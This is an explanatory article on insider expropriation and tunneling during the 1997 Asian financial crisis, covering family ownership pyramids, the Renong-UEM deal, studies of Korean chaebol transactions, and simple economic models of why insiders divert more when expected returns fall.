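# Insider Expropriation During the 1997 Asian Financial Crisis

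## What happened in 1997 and 1998, and who controlled the firms?

The Asian financial crisis was a collapse of currencies, share prices and bank lending that began in Thailand in July 1997 and spread within months to most of East Asia. Insider expropriation occurs when insiders take a firm's resources, legally or illegally, at the expense of its other investors. Economists connected the two soon after the crisis. Most of the region's listed companies each had a single family that held the deciding votes, and outside shareholders could expect little help from the courts. The families may have taken more from their firms once business turned bad, or investors may have sold their shares because they expected the families to do so.

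### From the float of the baht to the recovery

The economies that suffered most had been among the fastest-growing in the world. Carson and Clark's *Asian Financial Crisis*, a short history for the Federal Reserve, puts their growth in the preceding decade at more than 5% a year and often close to 10%. Governments held their currencies steady against the dollar, and banks and companies borrowed heavily abroad, often short-term, as if the exchange rate would not change.

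On 2 July 1997 the Thai authorities, who had used up much of their foreign reserves defending the baht, let it float. It lost about 20% at once, according to the World Bank's *East Asia's financial crisis* (1998). A Thai firm with a debt of one million dollars owed the equivalent of 24.7 million baht at the end of June and 55.5 million at the currency's low point in January 1998, while its income was still mostly in baht. Many such firms could not repay their debts, which weakened their banks, and foreign lenders began to withdraw from other countries that looked similar.

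Nanto (1998), in *The 1997-98 Asian Financial Crisis*, a report for the US Congress, described two rounds of depreciation. By the end of September the baht had lost almost a third of its value and the Indonesian rupiah a quarter, while the Korean won had fallen only 3%. The won then lost more than half its value by 23 December, and South Korea came close to default. At a meeting hosted by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York on 24 December, the American banks most exposed to South Korea agreed to roll over their short-term loans. The International Monetary Fund, other lenders and several governments assembled $118 billion in loans for Thailand, Indonesia and South Korea, conditional on reforms to banks and public finances.

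The table shows how far each currency and stock index fell from the end of June 1997 to its lowest point up to 13 May 1998. The figures come from *Changes in Exchange Rate to US Dollar and Stock Price Indices*, by Japan's Ministry of Finance.

| Economy | Fall of currency against the dollar | Date of low | Fall of stock index | Date of low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thailand | 55.5% | 12 Jan 1998 | 35.7% | 12 Jan 1998 |
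| Indonesia | 81.2% | 26 Jan 1998 | 53.1% | 15 Dec 1997 |
| South Korea | 54.9% | 23 Dec 1997 | 53.0% | 12 Dec 1997 |
| Malaysia | 46.4% | 9 Jan 1998 | 55.7% | 12 Jan 1998 |
| Philippines | 41.5% | 7 Jan 1998 | 46.0% | 9 Jan 1998 |

These figures omit any lower point after 13 May. The stock indices are also in local currency, so foreign investors lost on the exchange rate as well as on share prices. An investment of $100 in the Jakarta index at the end of June 1997 was worth about $13 by 13 May 1998. Some writers measure depreciation by the rise in the local price of a dollar, which gives much larger numbers. The book *The Asian financial crisis* puts the rupiah's depreciation between July 1997 and September 1998 at 354%, which means that a rupiah bought 78% fewer dollars.

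*The Origin of the Asian Financial Turmoil* (1998), a Reserve Bank of Australia paper, ranks the largest six-month depreciations since 1970, adjusted for inflation and trade patterns. Indonesia's, at 68%, is third, behind Kuwait's in 1990 and Nigeria's in 1986, and South Korea, Malaysia and Thailand are all in the top twenty.

In Indonesia the crisis became political, and President Suharto fell in 1998 after 31 years in office. *Does Democratization Promote Competition*, a World Bank study, counts 86 firms that belonged to members of his family. Currencies elsewhere in the region had regained part of their losses by the spring of 1998, though Korean shares in mid-May were within half a percent of their December low. Carson and Clark date the end of the crisis to December 1998, and a strong recovery followed in 1999.

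Large Korean firms began to fail before the baht floated on 2 July 1997. Joh (2004), in *The Korean Economic Crisis and Corporate Governance System*, reports that six of the thirty largest chaebol, the country's family-run business groups, defaulted during 1997, starting with Hanbo on 23 January. Joh concludes that low profits and weak control over owners caused the Korean collapse, and that foreign lenders only made it worse. Her claim that the six failed before other Asian economies collapsed is too strong, since by her own dates Kia, Haitai and New-Core defaulted after 2 July. But Hanbo, Sammi and Jinro defaulted before then, so the currency crisis cannot have caused their failures.

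### Families and their votes

A share in a company carries two kinds of rights, and a family can hold very different amounts of each. Cash-flow rights are the fraction of a firm's profits an owner is entitled to. Control rights are the fraction of its votes an owner controls, directly or through other firms. A controlling shareholder is the family, person or state body with enough votes to decide what the firm does. Minority shareholders are the outside owners, who have a claim on the profits but no say in how the firm earns or spends them.

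Claessens, Djankov and Lang (2000), in *The separation of ownership and control in East Asian Corporations*, traced the owners of 2,980 listed companies in nine East Asian economies. The data are from the end of 1996, half a year before the crisis. When a shareholder was another company, they looked for that company's owners, and so on up the chain. They counted relatives as a single owner. More than two-thirds of the firms had a single controlling shareholder.

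The share of firms with a controlling owner depends on how many votes count as control. *Expropriation of Minority Shareholders in East Asia* (Claessens, Djankov and colleagues, 2000), a companion paper on the same firms, found that 80% had an owner with at least 10% of the votes and 56% had an owner with at least 20%. Japan lowers these averages because it supplied 1,240 of the firms, most of which had no dominant owner. Outside Japan, 81% of the firms had an owner with at least 20% of the votes.

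These owners were mostly families, who usually managed the firms too. In the United States and Britain, the standard concern is that professional managers will neglect dispersed shareholders. Claessens and Fan (2002) argue in *Corporate Governance in Asia* that the conflict in Asia was between the controlling owner, who was often also the manager, and the other shareholders. They think ownership was most probably so concentrated because investor protection was weak. Investor protection here means the laws, courts and disclosure rules that deter expropriation, including how well they are enforced. An owner who cannot rely on a court to uphold a contract is better off with enough votes to enforce it directly. Claessens and Fan add that concentrated ownership may also affect investor protection, since a few families who own much of an economy can influence how willing the state is to enforce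 the rules.

*Who Controls East Asian Corporations*, a World Bank note from 1999, reports that the ten largest families controlled half of listed companies by market value in Indonesia, the Philippines and Thailand, and about a third in Hong Kong and South Korea.

### A pyramid, worked through

A family can control most of a company's votes without owning most of its shares. *Corporate Governance, Economic Entrenchment and Growth* (Morck, Wolfenzon and Yeung, 2004) describes three devices for this that are common outside the United States and Britain: pyramids, cross-shareholdings and shares with extra votes. Shares with extra votes were rare in East Asia. A pyramid is a chain of companies in which each holds a controlling stake in the next.

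Suppose a family owns 51% of company A, A owns 51% of company B, and B owns 51% of company C. The family has a majority in A, so it decides how A votes in B, and through B it decides what C does. Its claim on C's profits is much smaller, because outside shareholders take 49% at every level:

0.51 × 0.51 × 0.51 = 0.133

The family therefore controls C but is entitled to only about 13% of its profits. Researchers usually set control rights equal to the smallest stake in the ownership chain, which here is 51%. The wedge is control rights minus cash-flow rights, or about 38 percentage points.

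Now suppose the family orders C to transfer 100 in value to D, a company the family owns outright. C might sell D a building for 100 less than it is worth, or pay D 100 too much for supplies. The value of C drops by 100, and the loss passes up the chain of ownership. The outside shareholders of C bear 49, those of B bear 25 and those of A bear 12.7. The family loses the remaining 13.3 through its stake in A but gains 100 through D. Its net gain of 86.7 equals the total loss of the outside shareholders.

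This kind of transfer is called tunneling, which means expropriating a firm's assets or profits by moving them to the insider or to a company in which the insider has a larger stake. It can be profitable for the insider even when most of the value is wasted. If 80 of the 100 is lost because D has no use for the building or because disguising the deal is expensive, the family still receives 20 against a loss of 13.3. A family that held its 51% of C directly would lose money on the same deal, because it would receive 20 against a loss of 51. A sole owner of C could never gain, because he would already own everything he transferred.

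The example leaves out every cost that might deter the family, such as a lawsuit, a fine, or the lower price that wary investors will pay the next time a company in the group sells shares. These costs increase the gain the family needs to make the transfer worthwhile.

Cross-shareholdings, in which companies in a group hold stakes in each other, have a similar effect but are harder to follow. In a Japanese case described by Claessens and colleagues, Yasuda Life Insurance held 4.4% of Fuji Bank directly. When they added the stakes in the bank held by other companies in the group, Yasuda Life had 19.9% of the votes but only 5.4% of the cash-flow rights.

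### How large the wedge was in practice

Most firms in the region looked less extreme than company C. The next table gives figures from Claessens and colleagues for the five crisis countries. It counts a firm as family-controlled if a family held at least 20% of the votes. The other columns cover all firms whose largest shareholder, family or not, met that threshold, and the last column gives the proportion of those firms in which that shareholder's votes exceeded its cash-flow rights by any amount.

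| Economy | Firms under family control | Average cash-flow rights | Average control rights | Firms with any wedge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | 71.5% | 28.7% | 38.2% | 64% |
| Malaysia | 67.2% | 27.8% | 33.7% | 42% |
| Thailand | 61.6% | 38.3% | 40.9% | 16% |
| South Korea | 48.4% | 24.7% | 28.9% | 33% |
| Philippines | 44.6% | 28.2% | 31.5% | 38% |

Outside Indonesia, most controlling shareholders had no measured wedge between their share of the votes and their share of the profits. Thailand, where the crisis began, had the smallest wedge of the five countries, and Claessens and Fan report that almost 80% of Thai controlling shareholders used neither pyramids nor cross-shareholdings. Minority shareholders can still be at risk without a wedge, because an owner with 40% of the profits keeps everything he diverts and bears only 40% of the loss. But a theory based on the wedge alone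 would have trouble explaining the Thai case.

The measured wedge is probably too small, though, and in South Korea perhaps much too small. The data cover only listed companies, and only 14 of Samsung's 55 affiliates were listed at the end of 1996. In *Disentangling the Incentive and Entrenchment Effects of Large Shareholdings*, Claessens, Djankov and colleagues (2002) give the example of Samsung Life Insurance, an unlisted company that owned part of the listed Samsung Corporation and was controlled by the same family. The data leave the votes attached to that stake out of the family's total, even though the family controlled them.

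### Why researchers turned to share prices

Unlisted affiliates are also a likely destination for diverted money. The journalist Michael Backman, quoted by Claessens and colleagues in their 2000 paper, described a typical Asian group as having a private holding company at the top, the best assets in private hands below it, and the listed companies at the base. In his account, the listed companies raised cash from the public and passed it up through internal deals in exchange for less profitable assets.

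To prove expropriation in a given case, an outsider would have to find the transaction, identify the owner on the other side and show that the price was unfair. The first two steps depend on disclosures that the controlling family itself prepares. The third requires a market price, which often does not exist, because a group's companies trade with each other all the time and much of that trade is legitimate. Searching press archives, Claessens and colleagues still found more than 200 accounts of expropriation in the nine economies between 1992 and 1996. Such accounts establish that insiders took money from firms, as do documented transfers from the crisis years, but nobody can estimate from newspaper stories how common the practice was or whether it was growing.

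Share prices are available for every listed firm on every trading day, and they should indirectly reflect how much profit investors expect controlling owners to divert. If investors expect a company to earn 100 a year and its controlling family to divert 20, they will pay for a claim on 80. A firm should therefore sell for less than a similar firm if its owner has more reason to divert profits.

In their 2002 article, Claessens and colleagues tested this on 1,301 non-financial firms outside Japan, using prices from the end of 1996. They compared each firm's market value with the book value of its assets, a ratio close to Tobin's Q. The ratio was higher where the largest shareholder had more cash-flow rights and lower where the wedge was wider. A wedge wider by one standard deviation, a typical difference between firms, went with a ratio lower by about 5% of the average. They attributed this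 discount to expropriation, but there are other possible explanations, such as that firms at the bottom of a pyramid might have had poorer prospects. In an earlier version of the test, the result barely held when they dropped all pyramid firms. In that version they also tested each economy separately, and the discount was large in Indonesia but statistically indistinguishable from zero in Malaysia, Singapore and Taiwan.

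Joh uses reported profits instead of share prices because she thinks Korean share prices were unlikely to reflect all the available information. Across 4,702 yearly observations of listed Korean firms from 1993 to 1997, she finds lower profits where the wedge was wider. The effect is modest, as a wedge ten percentage points wider went with profits lower by about 0.2% of sales. A similar result from a different measure is useful, although the accounts come from the same insiders whose conduct is in question.

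Share prices are weaker evidence of expropriation during the crisis than before it. By 1996 investors had already marked down the firms they distrusted, so expropriation could push prices lower only if investors came to expect more of it than before. Prices were also falling because dollar debts had grown and customers had stopped buying, and the effects of these causes can't be separated by looking at share prices alone. Johnson, Boone and colleagues (1999), in *Corporate Governance in the Asian Financial Crisis*, found that measures of investor protection explained the falls across countries better than standard macroeconomic measures did. They offered more expropriation in bad times as "a possible explanation".

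## What did insiders take from their firms during the crisis?

On 17 November 1997 United Engineers (Malaysia) (UEM), a large construction company, announced that it had bought 32.6% of its parent, Renong. It paid more than RM2.3 billion, or about $670 million at that week's exchange rate. Halim Saad, Renong's executive chairman, effectively controlled both companies. UEM's outside shareholders, who had invested in a construction business, now owned, through UEM, a large stake in the company that controlled it.

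Most of the share prices below come from Lim Kit Siang, who led Malaysia's parliamentary opposition and wanted the deal cancelled. He gave them in *UEM-Renong deal is a national catastrophe*, a speech of 20 November 1997, and *One way to restore some investor confidence*, a statement five days later. His figures agree with press reports where the two overlap, but his account of the motives is partisan and parts of it are doubtful.

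### UEM buys a third of its parent

UEM bought 722.88 million Renong shares, according to the Malaysian news site Malaysiakini. Lim puts the average price at RM3.24 and says that UEM borrowed about RM2.4 billion to pay for them, even though it was rich in cash. Renong's shares stood at RM2.90 before the announcement, so UEM paid about RM2.34 billion for shares with a market value of RM2.10 billion. The premium was just under 12%, close to the 11% reported in Euromoney's *Malaysia*.

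Renong's price then collapsed. The table multiplies Lim's prices by 723 million shares to show what UEM's stake was worth and how far that fell short of the cost.

| Date | Renong share price | Value of UEM's stake | Paper loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 November | RM2.90 | RM2,097 million | RM246 million |
| 19 November | RM1.90 | RM1,374 million | RM969 million |
| 20 November | RM1.69 | RM1,222 million | RM1,121 million |
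| 24 November | RM1.80 | RM1,301 million | RM1,041 million |

Lim told Parliament that UEM had lost RM969 million in two days, which is correct as a paper loss. Whoever sold UEM the Renong shares received only about RM246 million more than the shares were worth at the market price of 17 November. The rest of the loss came from the fall in Renong's share price after the purchase.

Even the RM246 million is uncertain. Halim said that UEM had bought the shares in a series of transactions on the open market. The Kuala Lumpur index had been falling for weeks, from 802 before the autumn budget to 667 by the day of the announcement. If UEM bought steadily through those weeks, RM3.24 might be close to the average market price on the days it bought, with no premium. Lim replied that only about 112 million Renong shares had changed hands on the open market in the previous month, roughly 15% of what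 UEM acquired. If his figure was right, UEM must have bought most of its stake in private sales, where the buyer and seller can agree on any price, unless it had started buying much earlier.

UEM's shares fell 54% in three trading days, from RM6.25 to RM2.90. Over the same days, Renong fell 42% and the index fell 20%. The index closed at 667.29 on Monday 17 November, 622.09 on Tuesday, 603.49 on Wednesday and 536.62 on Thursday, so more than half of its fall came on the third day, when it lost 11%. These daily figures do not support Lim's claim, which Malaysiakini repeated in 2013, that the deal caused the whole fall in the index.

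Euromoney attributes an 11% one-day fall, a few days after the UEM news, to the government's announcement that it would take over the Bakun dam, a RM5.3 billion project in Sarawak, from the businessman Ting Pek Khiing. This is almost certainly the same day. Excluding that day, the index fell by 9.6% in the two days after the UEM announcement, and the regional crisis probably accounts for some of that. The fall in UEM's shares is better evidence of what investors thought of the deal, because it was much larger than the market's.

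### Who received the money

A transfer counts as tunneling only if the insider gains from it, and in this case the gain is much harder to establish than the payment. According to Malaysiakini, it was still unclear in 2013 where the 723 million shares had come from.

Lim called the deal a bail-out of Renong, which had heavy debts. But if UEM bought existing shares, as Halim's account implies, the money went to the sellers, not to Renong. If the sellers were Halim or people close to him, they received the premium and also disposed of a third of a troubled company in a falling market, which they could hardly have done on the exchange without driving the price down. That would be tunneling on a very large scale. If the sellers were unconnected investors, they kept the premium, and Halim gained control because a company he already ran now held a third of Renong's votes.

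The finance minister, Anwar Ibrahim, defended the purchase in Parliament on 24 November. By Lim's account, he compared it to the share buy-backs that companies in many countries make when their prices have fallen sharply, and cited IBM's recent $3.5 billion buy-back. Lim answered that IBM's shares had risen on the news while UEM's had halved. A more basic flaw in the comparison is that IBM's buy-back paid its own shareholders, whereas UEM's cash went to shareholders of Renong. Any support for Renong's price therefore came partly at the expense of UEM's outside owners, who received nothing.

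Another defence emerged in 2013, when a former UEM director, Syed Amin Al-Jeffri, signed a statutory declaration about the deal, which Malaysiakini reported. Syed Amin said that UEM's managing director had proposed the purchase to the board and told it that Anwar had requested it to protect UEM from a hostile foreign takeover and to push up the stock market. According to the declaration, the managing director passed around a letter from Anwar and then took it back. The board voted in favour with one abstention. Its conditions included that UEM's shareholders approve the purchase at a meeting and that Halim and his companies abstain from that vote.

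If this is accurate, the deal was partly a political favour to the market, and the board tried to protect the outside shareholders. But the evidence is weak, because Syed Amin was recalling events from sixteen years before, the managing director had died, and the board did not have the letter. He also placed the board meeting "between late 1999 and early 2000 or thereabout", two years after UEM bought the shares. Malaysiakini took the declaration as proof that the board had approved the purchase, but a declaration with the wrong date cannot settle the question. Two independent directors, Earnest Zulliger and Thomas Lee, resigned at the time of the purchase, which had led to speculation that the board had not approved it.

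According to Syed Amin, the board also required that Halim get a put-and-call option on the Renong shares. A put is a right to sell at an agreed price, and a call is a right to buy. Under the arrangement that followed, Halim was to buy the Renong stake back from UEM. If he had paid enough to cover UEM's costs, UEM's original purchase of the shares would have amounted to a very large loan to its controlling shareholder. UEM's outside shareholders would have borne the risk of that loan but might not have lost money in the end.

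Halim did not buy the stake back on time. The South China Morning Post's *Renong-UEM deal irks investors* reported that the companies had extended his deadline by 15 months, from February 2001 to mid-May 2002. Analysts told the paper that this amounted to a personal default and ignored the interests of minority shareholders. One thought Halim could not raise the money. The extension is in some ways clearer evidence of expropriation than the original purchase, because the beneficiary is known. UEM had a claim on Halim, and companies he controlled gave him more time to pay.

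### The waiver and the fine

Malaysian takeover rules required anyone who acquired 33% of a company to make a general offer to buy out all the other shareholders. This allowed small investors to sell when a large investor did. UEM's 32.6% was just under the threshold, but UEM had still sought a waiver from the Foreign Investment Committee, the government body that granted them, probably because shareholders linked to UEM already owned a large part of Renong. The committee granted the waiver on 5 November, twelve days before the public heard of the deal. Lim learned this from Halim's press conference.

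Anwar told Parliament that UEM now had 76.9% of Renong, a figure that presumably includes its allies' shares, and that this broke one of the committee's conditions. The government therefore withdrew the waiver, and UEM would have to offer to buy the remaining 23.1%. Lim welcomed the decision but estimated it would cost UEM another RM1.6 billion or more.

The two groups of minority shareholders therefore wanted opposite things. Renong's wanted the general offer because they could sell to UEM at far more than the market price. For UEM's shareholders, the offer would have made a bad purchase worse, because at RM3.24 a share UEM would have paid about RM740 million more for the remaining stake than it was worth on 24 November. Lim's own remedy was to cancel the whole deal, which would have suited UEM's shareholders best.

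Anwar also said UEM would be fined and reprimanded for failing to disclose the purchase in time. Lim pointed out that the maximum fine for the disclosure offence was RM5,000, or about $1,400, on a deal of RM2.34 billion. Shareholders who objected could sue under the section of the Companies Act that protects minority shareholders, but they would have had to bear the cost of enforcement after already losing money. Much later, Malaysia's anti-corruption agency seized Ilham Tower, a skyscraper in Kuala Lumpur. According to Malaysiakini's *A look back at 1997 Renong-UEM deal*, press reports connected the seizure to a money-laundering investigation into the deal and its supposed link to another former finance minister, Daim Zainuddin. Officials never confirmed the connection, and the seizure is not a finding that anyone took anything.

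The UEM waiver was the second of its kind in two months. In March 1997, before the crisis, Malaysian Resources Corporation was due to offer RM15.20 a share for the newspaper publisher New Straits Times Press and RM5.20 a share for the broadcaster TV3. By September, share prices had fallen sharply, and the company announced that the committee had released it from the obligation. Lim estimated that the waiver cost the minority shareholders of the two media companies about RM2.3 billion.

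This case differs from UEM's. No assets left either media company, and the outside shareholders of Malaysian Resources Corporation may have gained, since their company kept its money. The other shareholders lost a promise made at pre-crisis prices, just when it had become valuable to them and expensive to keep.

### Deals inside Korean business groups

A scandal like UEM's may be famous because it was unusual. To learn whether insiders routinely took money, a researcher needs to examine a whole class of transactions, including those nobody complained about. Two studies of the Korean chaebol come close to doing this.

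Bae, Kang and Kim (2002) studied mergers by Korean firms from 1981 to 1997, so nearly all the deals came before the crisis. When a firm that belonged to a chaebol announced an acquisition, its share price fell on average. Its outside shareholders lost money, but the controlling shareholder gained on average, because the acquisition raised the value of other firms in the group in which he also held shares. For example, a family might use a strong company in which it owns a small stake to buy a weak one in which it owns a large stake.

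The buyer's share price may fall for reasons other than tunneling. In a more recent study of chaebol mergers, Kim, Lee and Park again found lower returns for chaebol buyers and asked whether the cause was tunneling or selection, meaning that the chaebol firms that make acquisitions may differ from other buyers to begin with. If they tend to be firms that have run out of good projects, their shares might fall on the news of a merger even at a fair price. The gain to the rest of the group is harder to explain by selection, so it is stronger evidence of tunneling than the fall in the buyer's price.

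*Business Groups and Tunneling* (Baek, Kang and Lee, 2006) studies private securities offerings, in which a firm sells shares, or bonds that can become shares, to a chosen buyer instead of to the public. An earlier version of the paper describes the sample as a comprehensive set of these offerings by Korean firms from 1989 to 2000, so it covers years before and after the crisis as well.

These sales are convenient for tunneling because insiders can gain from a price that is too high or too low. Suppose a family owns 40% of the issuer and 10% of the buyer, and the issuer sells the buyer securities worth 100 for 120. The buyer overpays by 20, so the family gains 8 through its stake in the issuer and loses 2 through its stake in the buyer, for a net gain of 6. The buyer's outside shareholders lose 18, of which 12 goes to the issuer's outside shareholders. If the family's stakes were reversed,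 it would gain by setting the price too low.

Baek and colleagues found that prices moved in the family's favour when a chaebol firm sold securities at a premium to another member of its group and the controlling shareholder stood to gain overall. The issuer's return on the announcement was 8.8% higher than for other issuers, and the buyer's was 5.8% lower than for other buyers. The two percentages need not be equal, because the firms differ in size.

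This is better evidence than a low share price alone, because the researchers knew who was on each side of the deal, what the buyer had paid and how much of each firm the family owned. The result also depends partly on whether the family gained from the deal, which is hard to explain if the premium was a signal of support. A group that overpays for an affiliate's securities may show that it will support that affiliate, and so raise the affiliate's share price, but investors should then react in much the same way whichever firm the family owns more of.

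The earlier version reports the reverse pattern when the price was too low. Chaebol issuers with good past performance did worse on the announcement when the discount was larger, and the chaebol buyers did better. Strong firms also lost more than others when they were the buyers. Much of the money seems to have come from the healthier members of the group. Some of it may have kept weak affiliates alive, but this differs from propping, in which a family supports a firm with its own money, because here most of the money came from other investors.

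Evidence from Korean accounts is less consistent. Chang and Shin (2003) examined the combined financial statements of chaebol for 1999 and 2000 and found that operating cash flows did not fit the tunneling hypothesis. This result is compatible with Baek and colleagues' findings, since a family that overprices a bond issue need not touch operating cash, but researchers did not find tunneling everywhere they looked.

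### Did transfers become more common?

None of this shows that insiders took more in 1997 and 1998 than they had before, because no study discussed here measures transfers before and during the crisis by the same method. Almost all the mergers that Bae, Kang and Kim studied came before the crisis. UEM is a single case. The returns of 8.8% and 5.8% that Baek and colleagues found are for offerings from 1989 to 2000, not for the crisis alone.

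The closest substitute is Joh's work on Korean profits. Claessens and Fan report that the link she found between a wide wedge between control and ownership and low profits was stronger in years of slow economic growth, as one would expect if controlling shareholders took more in bad times. She also found that profits were lower at firms that invested more in affiliated companies and higher at firms that invested more in unaffiliated ones, which suggests that the money went to the rest of the group.

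But profits don't directly measure what insiders took, and the causation may run the other way. Claessens and Fan describe a study by Chang of about 400 chaebol firms in which performance explained ownership but not the reverse. Chang argued that controlling owners use inside information to buy larger stakes in affiliates they know are doing well. If so, the firms in which a family owns little are the ones it expected to do badly, and they would probably suffer more in a bad year even if nobody stole from them. Joh's data also end in 1997, so they cover only the first months of the crisis.

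Black, Jang and colleagues (2015) came closer to measuring a change in tunneling, but for a later period. A 1999 Korean reform made boards more independent at firms with assets above 2 trillion won than at smaller ones. They compared the two groups and found evidence that better governance can raise a firm's value by reducing tunneling. They also noted that earlier work on emerging markets had shown very little about how governance raises value. Their result suggests that tunneling responds to changes in the rules, but it doesn't directly show whether tunneling rose when the economy shrank.

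The studies that claim expropriation rose during the crisis rely on firm value. *Ownership Structure, Corporate Governance, And Firm Value*, for example, uses Tobin's Q for more than 800 companies in eight countries. The studies look at which firms lost the most value and infer that investors expected insiders to take more. Investors may have been right, but these studies did not measure what insiders took.

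A direct count of expropriation would be hard to interpret even if somebody made one. Claessens and colleagues' search of press archives, which stopped at 1996, could in principle be extended through 1998. But journalists look harder at companies during a crash, and angry shareholders talk to them more, so an increase in stories might reflect only more attention. Counting intragroup deals would avoid that problem, but the number of deals could rise sharply with no change in how fair they were, because affiliates that can no longer borrow from banks turn to the rest of the group for money.

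It would be more informative to compare whether the terms of intragroup deals moved further in the family's favour after July 1997 than before. The Korean offerings seem to be the best evidence for this, since they include deals from both periods and the researchers could estimate the family's gain in each. Bertrand, Mehta and Mullainathan (2002) used a method in India that does not need deal prices. They followed shocks to one firm's earnings through the other firms in its group, and found significant tunneling through non-operating profits, which come from sources other than a firm's main business. The same test could show whether more of each firm's earnings went missing in Thailand or Indonesia once the crisis began, if the firms' accounts from those years are good enough.

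## Why would an insider take more when expected returns fall?

An insider who owns part of a company and takes its money loses his share of what that money would have earned. When the company's expected returns fall, he loses less by taking it. Johnson and colleagues used this reasoning to suggest that worse prospects led managers to expropriate more, making share prices fall further than the worse prospects alone would have. Their explanation relies heavily on this reasoning because there is no direct measure of how the amount insiders took changed. Other economists have changed the assumptions behind it and reached quite different results.

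### A one-period model

*Propping and Tunneling* (Friedman, Johnson and Mitton, 2003) briefly restates the model before extending it. A company has an amount I of retained earnings, or cash from past profits. An insider controls the company and is entitled to a share α of its profits. He takes an amount S for himself and invests the rest at a gross return of R, so each unit invested becomes R units. At R = 1.2 the company makes 20% on what it invests, and at R = 0.5 it loses half. The insider knows R when he decides how much to take, but the outside investors never learn it.

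Taking an amount S costs the insider S²/(2k), which can represent legal risk, fees and the trouble of disguising the transfer. The marginal cost is S/k, so it rises as he takes more. Once he has taken 10, it is 0.5 if k is 20 but only 0.125 if k is 80, so a higher k means weaker investor protection. Friedman and colleagues assume that k is no greater than I, so the insider never wants to take more than the company has.

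His payoff is his share of the proceeds, plus what he took, minus the cost of taking it:

αR(I − S) + S − S²/(2k)

If he takes one more unit, he gains 1, loses the αR that he would have received by investing it, and pays S/k. He stops when the gain equals the two costs, at 1 = αR + S/k, which gives:

S = k(1 − αR)

So the amount the insider takes, S, rises when the expected return, R, falls. An insider with 30% of the profits gets 0.36 from each unit he leaves in the company when R is 1.2, but only 0.15 when R is 0.5.

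The next table shows the effect of this fall in R on a company with I = 100. The outside investors' value is their share of what the company earns on the money left in it, (1 − α)R(I − S).

| Insider's share α | k | Taken at R = 1.2 | Taken at R = 0.5 | Outside value at R = 1.2 | Outside value at R = 0.5 | Fall in outside value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | no taking possible | 0 | 0 | 84.0 | 35.0 | 58% |
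| 0.3 | 20 | 12.8 | 17.0 | 73.2 | 29.1 | 60% |
| 0.3 | 80 | 51.2 | 68.0 | 41.0 | 11.2 | 73% |
| 0.1 | 80 | 70.4 | 76.0 | 32.0 | 10.8 | 66% |

In the first three rows, the insider owns 30%. With weak protection (k = 80), outside investors lose 73% of their value, compared with 58% at a company where nobody can take anything. The insider's payoff, after the cost of taking, falls only 16%, from 52.4 to 43.9, because he replaces most of his lost profits with the company's money.

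Most of the fall would have happened without expropriation, though. Expropriation adds 15 percentage points to the fall when k is 80 and only 2 when k is 20. The effect is large only if the insider already takes half the company's money in a good year. Investors know this, so they value their shares at 41 instead of 84 before anything goes wrong. Expropriation probably did not cause discounts that deep at ordinary listed companies in Asia. If it didn't, the model can explain why weakly protected shares fell somewhat further than others, but not why whole markets halved.

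R also has to stand for what money yields anywhere in the company, including in factories that it can't sell, because in the model the insider can only invest money or take it. In practice, an honest owner who expected to lose half of any money he invested would leave it in the bank.

### Small owners react less

In the model, outside investors do not necessarily lose the most at companies whose insiders own the least, even though those insiders have the least to lose by taking. An insider who owns 10% takes more than one who owns 30% at both levels of R, but the last row of the table shows that outside investors lose 66% of their value when the insider owns 10% and 73% when the insider owns 30%.

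An insider with a small stake responds less to a fall in the expected return, R, because he receives little of it. When R drops by 0.7, the amount taken, S, rises by 0.7 × k × α. That is 16.8 for the insider with 30% but only 5.6 for the insider with 10%, who was already taking 70.4 in the good year and had little left to add.

Substituting for S makes the outside value proportional to R(I − k + kαR). A higher α therefore makes the percentage fall larger for any numbers where k is below I and the insider takes something both before and after the shock. If k equals I, α makes no difference. A very high stake can reverse the result, because an insider takes nothing when αR exceeds 1. At R = 1.2, that would require a stake of more than 83% of the profits.

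The model implies that shares in companies with low-stake insiders trade at a lower price in any given year, which fits the discounts that Claessens and colleagues found at the end of 1996. But a lower starting price doesn't imply a larger fall. Many tests of the expropriation theory look for larger falls at companies whose insiders have low cash-flow rights or a wide wedge, so they need a different model.

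### How a low stake can mean a larger fall

Bae, Baek and colleagues (2012) offer an explanation in *Do controlling shareholders' expropriation incentives imply a link between corporate governance and firm value?*, and they apply it to the recovery as well as the crisis. In their model, a company that invests I receives π√I, where π measures how good its opportunities are and I is the amount the insider chooses to invest, not the amount the company starts with. Because of the square root, each additional unit invested earns less than the one before.

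The insider gets m from each unit he diverts. A higher m means weaker protection, since he keeps more of what he diverts. At investment I, one more unit adds απ/(2√I) to his share of the payoff. When capital is plentiful, he invests until this gain falls to m, which gives I = (απ/2m)².

At that level of investment, the company's payoff is απ²/(2m). If π halves, the payoff falls by three quarters whatever the insider's stake, because α scales the payoff by the same factor before and after. So diminishing returns alone don't produce larger falls at companies with low-stake insiders.

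The difference appears when capital is limited. Suppose each company has 100, m is 0.2, and π falls from 20 to 10.

| Insider's share α | Invested before | Invested after | Payoff before | Payoff after | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 100 | 100 | 200 | 100 | 50% |
| 0.3 | 100 | 56.3 | 200 | 75 | 62.5% |
| 0.2 | 100 | 25 | 200 | 50 | 75% |
| 0.1 | 25 | 6.3 | 100 | 25 | 75% |

Before the crisis, the insider with 40% would like to invest 400 but has only 100. His opportunities can halve before he has any reason to divert money, so his investors lose only from the downturn itself. The insider with 20% doesn't want to invest more than he has, so he starts diverting as soon as π drops. The same is true of an insider with 10%, so lowering the stake from 20% to 10% makes no further difference.

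The limit on capital is therefore the main reason insiders in this model take more when expected returns fall. It also matters that an insider may do best by taking nothing, since each unit he diverts costs him the same proportion of its value. In Johnson and colleagues' model, the first unit costs almost nothing to take, so nearly every insider takes something.

It is hard to know whether Asian companies were in the position of the table's first row. They had borrowed heavily before 1997, and a company with more cash than good projects has no margin. The crisis also cut off credit, which the table leaves out. If the capital of every company in it shrank from 100 to 25 as π halved, the insider with 40% would invest all 25 and his company's payoff would fall by 75%, to 50. Payoffs at the low-stake insiders' companies would fall by the same percentage, because those insiders would have diverted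 the missing money anyway. So a severe credit squeeze can hide the effect researchers are looking for, even if insiders behave as Bae and colleagues suppose.

A recovery reverses the effect. If π returns to 20 and capital stays at 100, as in the table, the payoff doubles at the company whose insider holds 40% and quadruples at the one whose insider holds 10%. Companies whose insiders hold low stakes should therefore fall further and rebound more, provided the insiders only diverted income and did not take what the business needs to operate.

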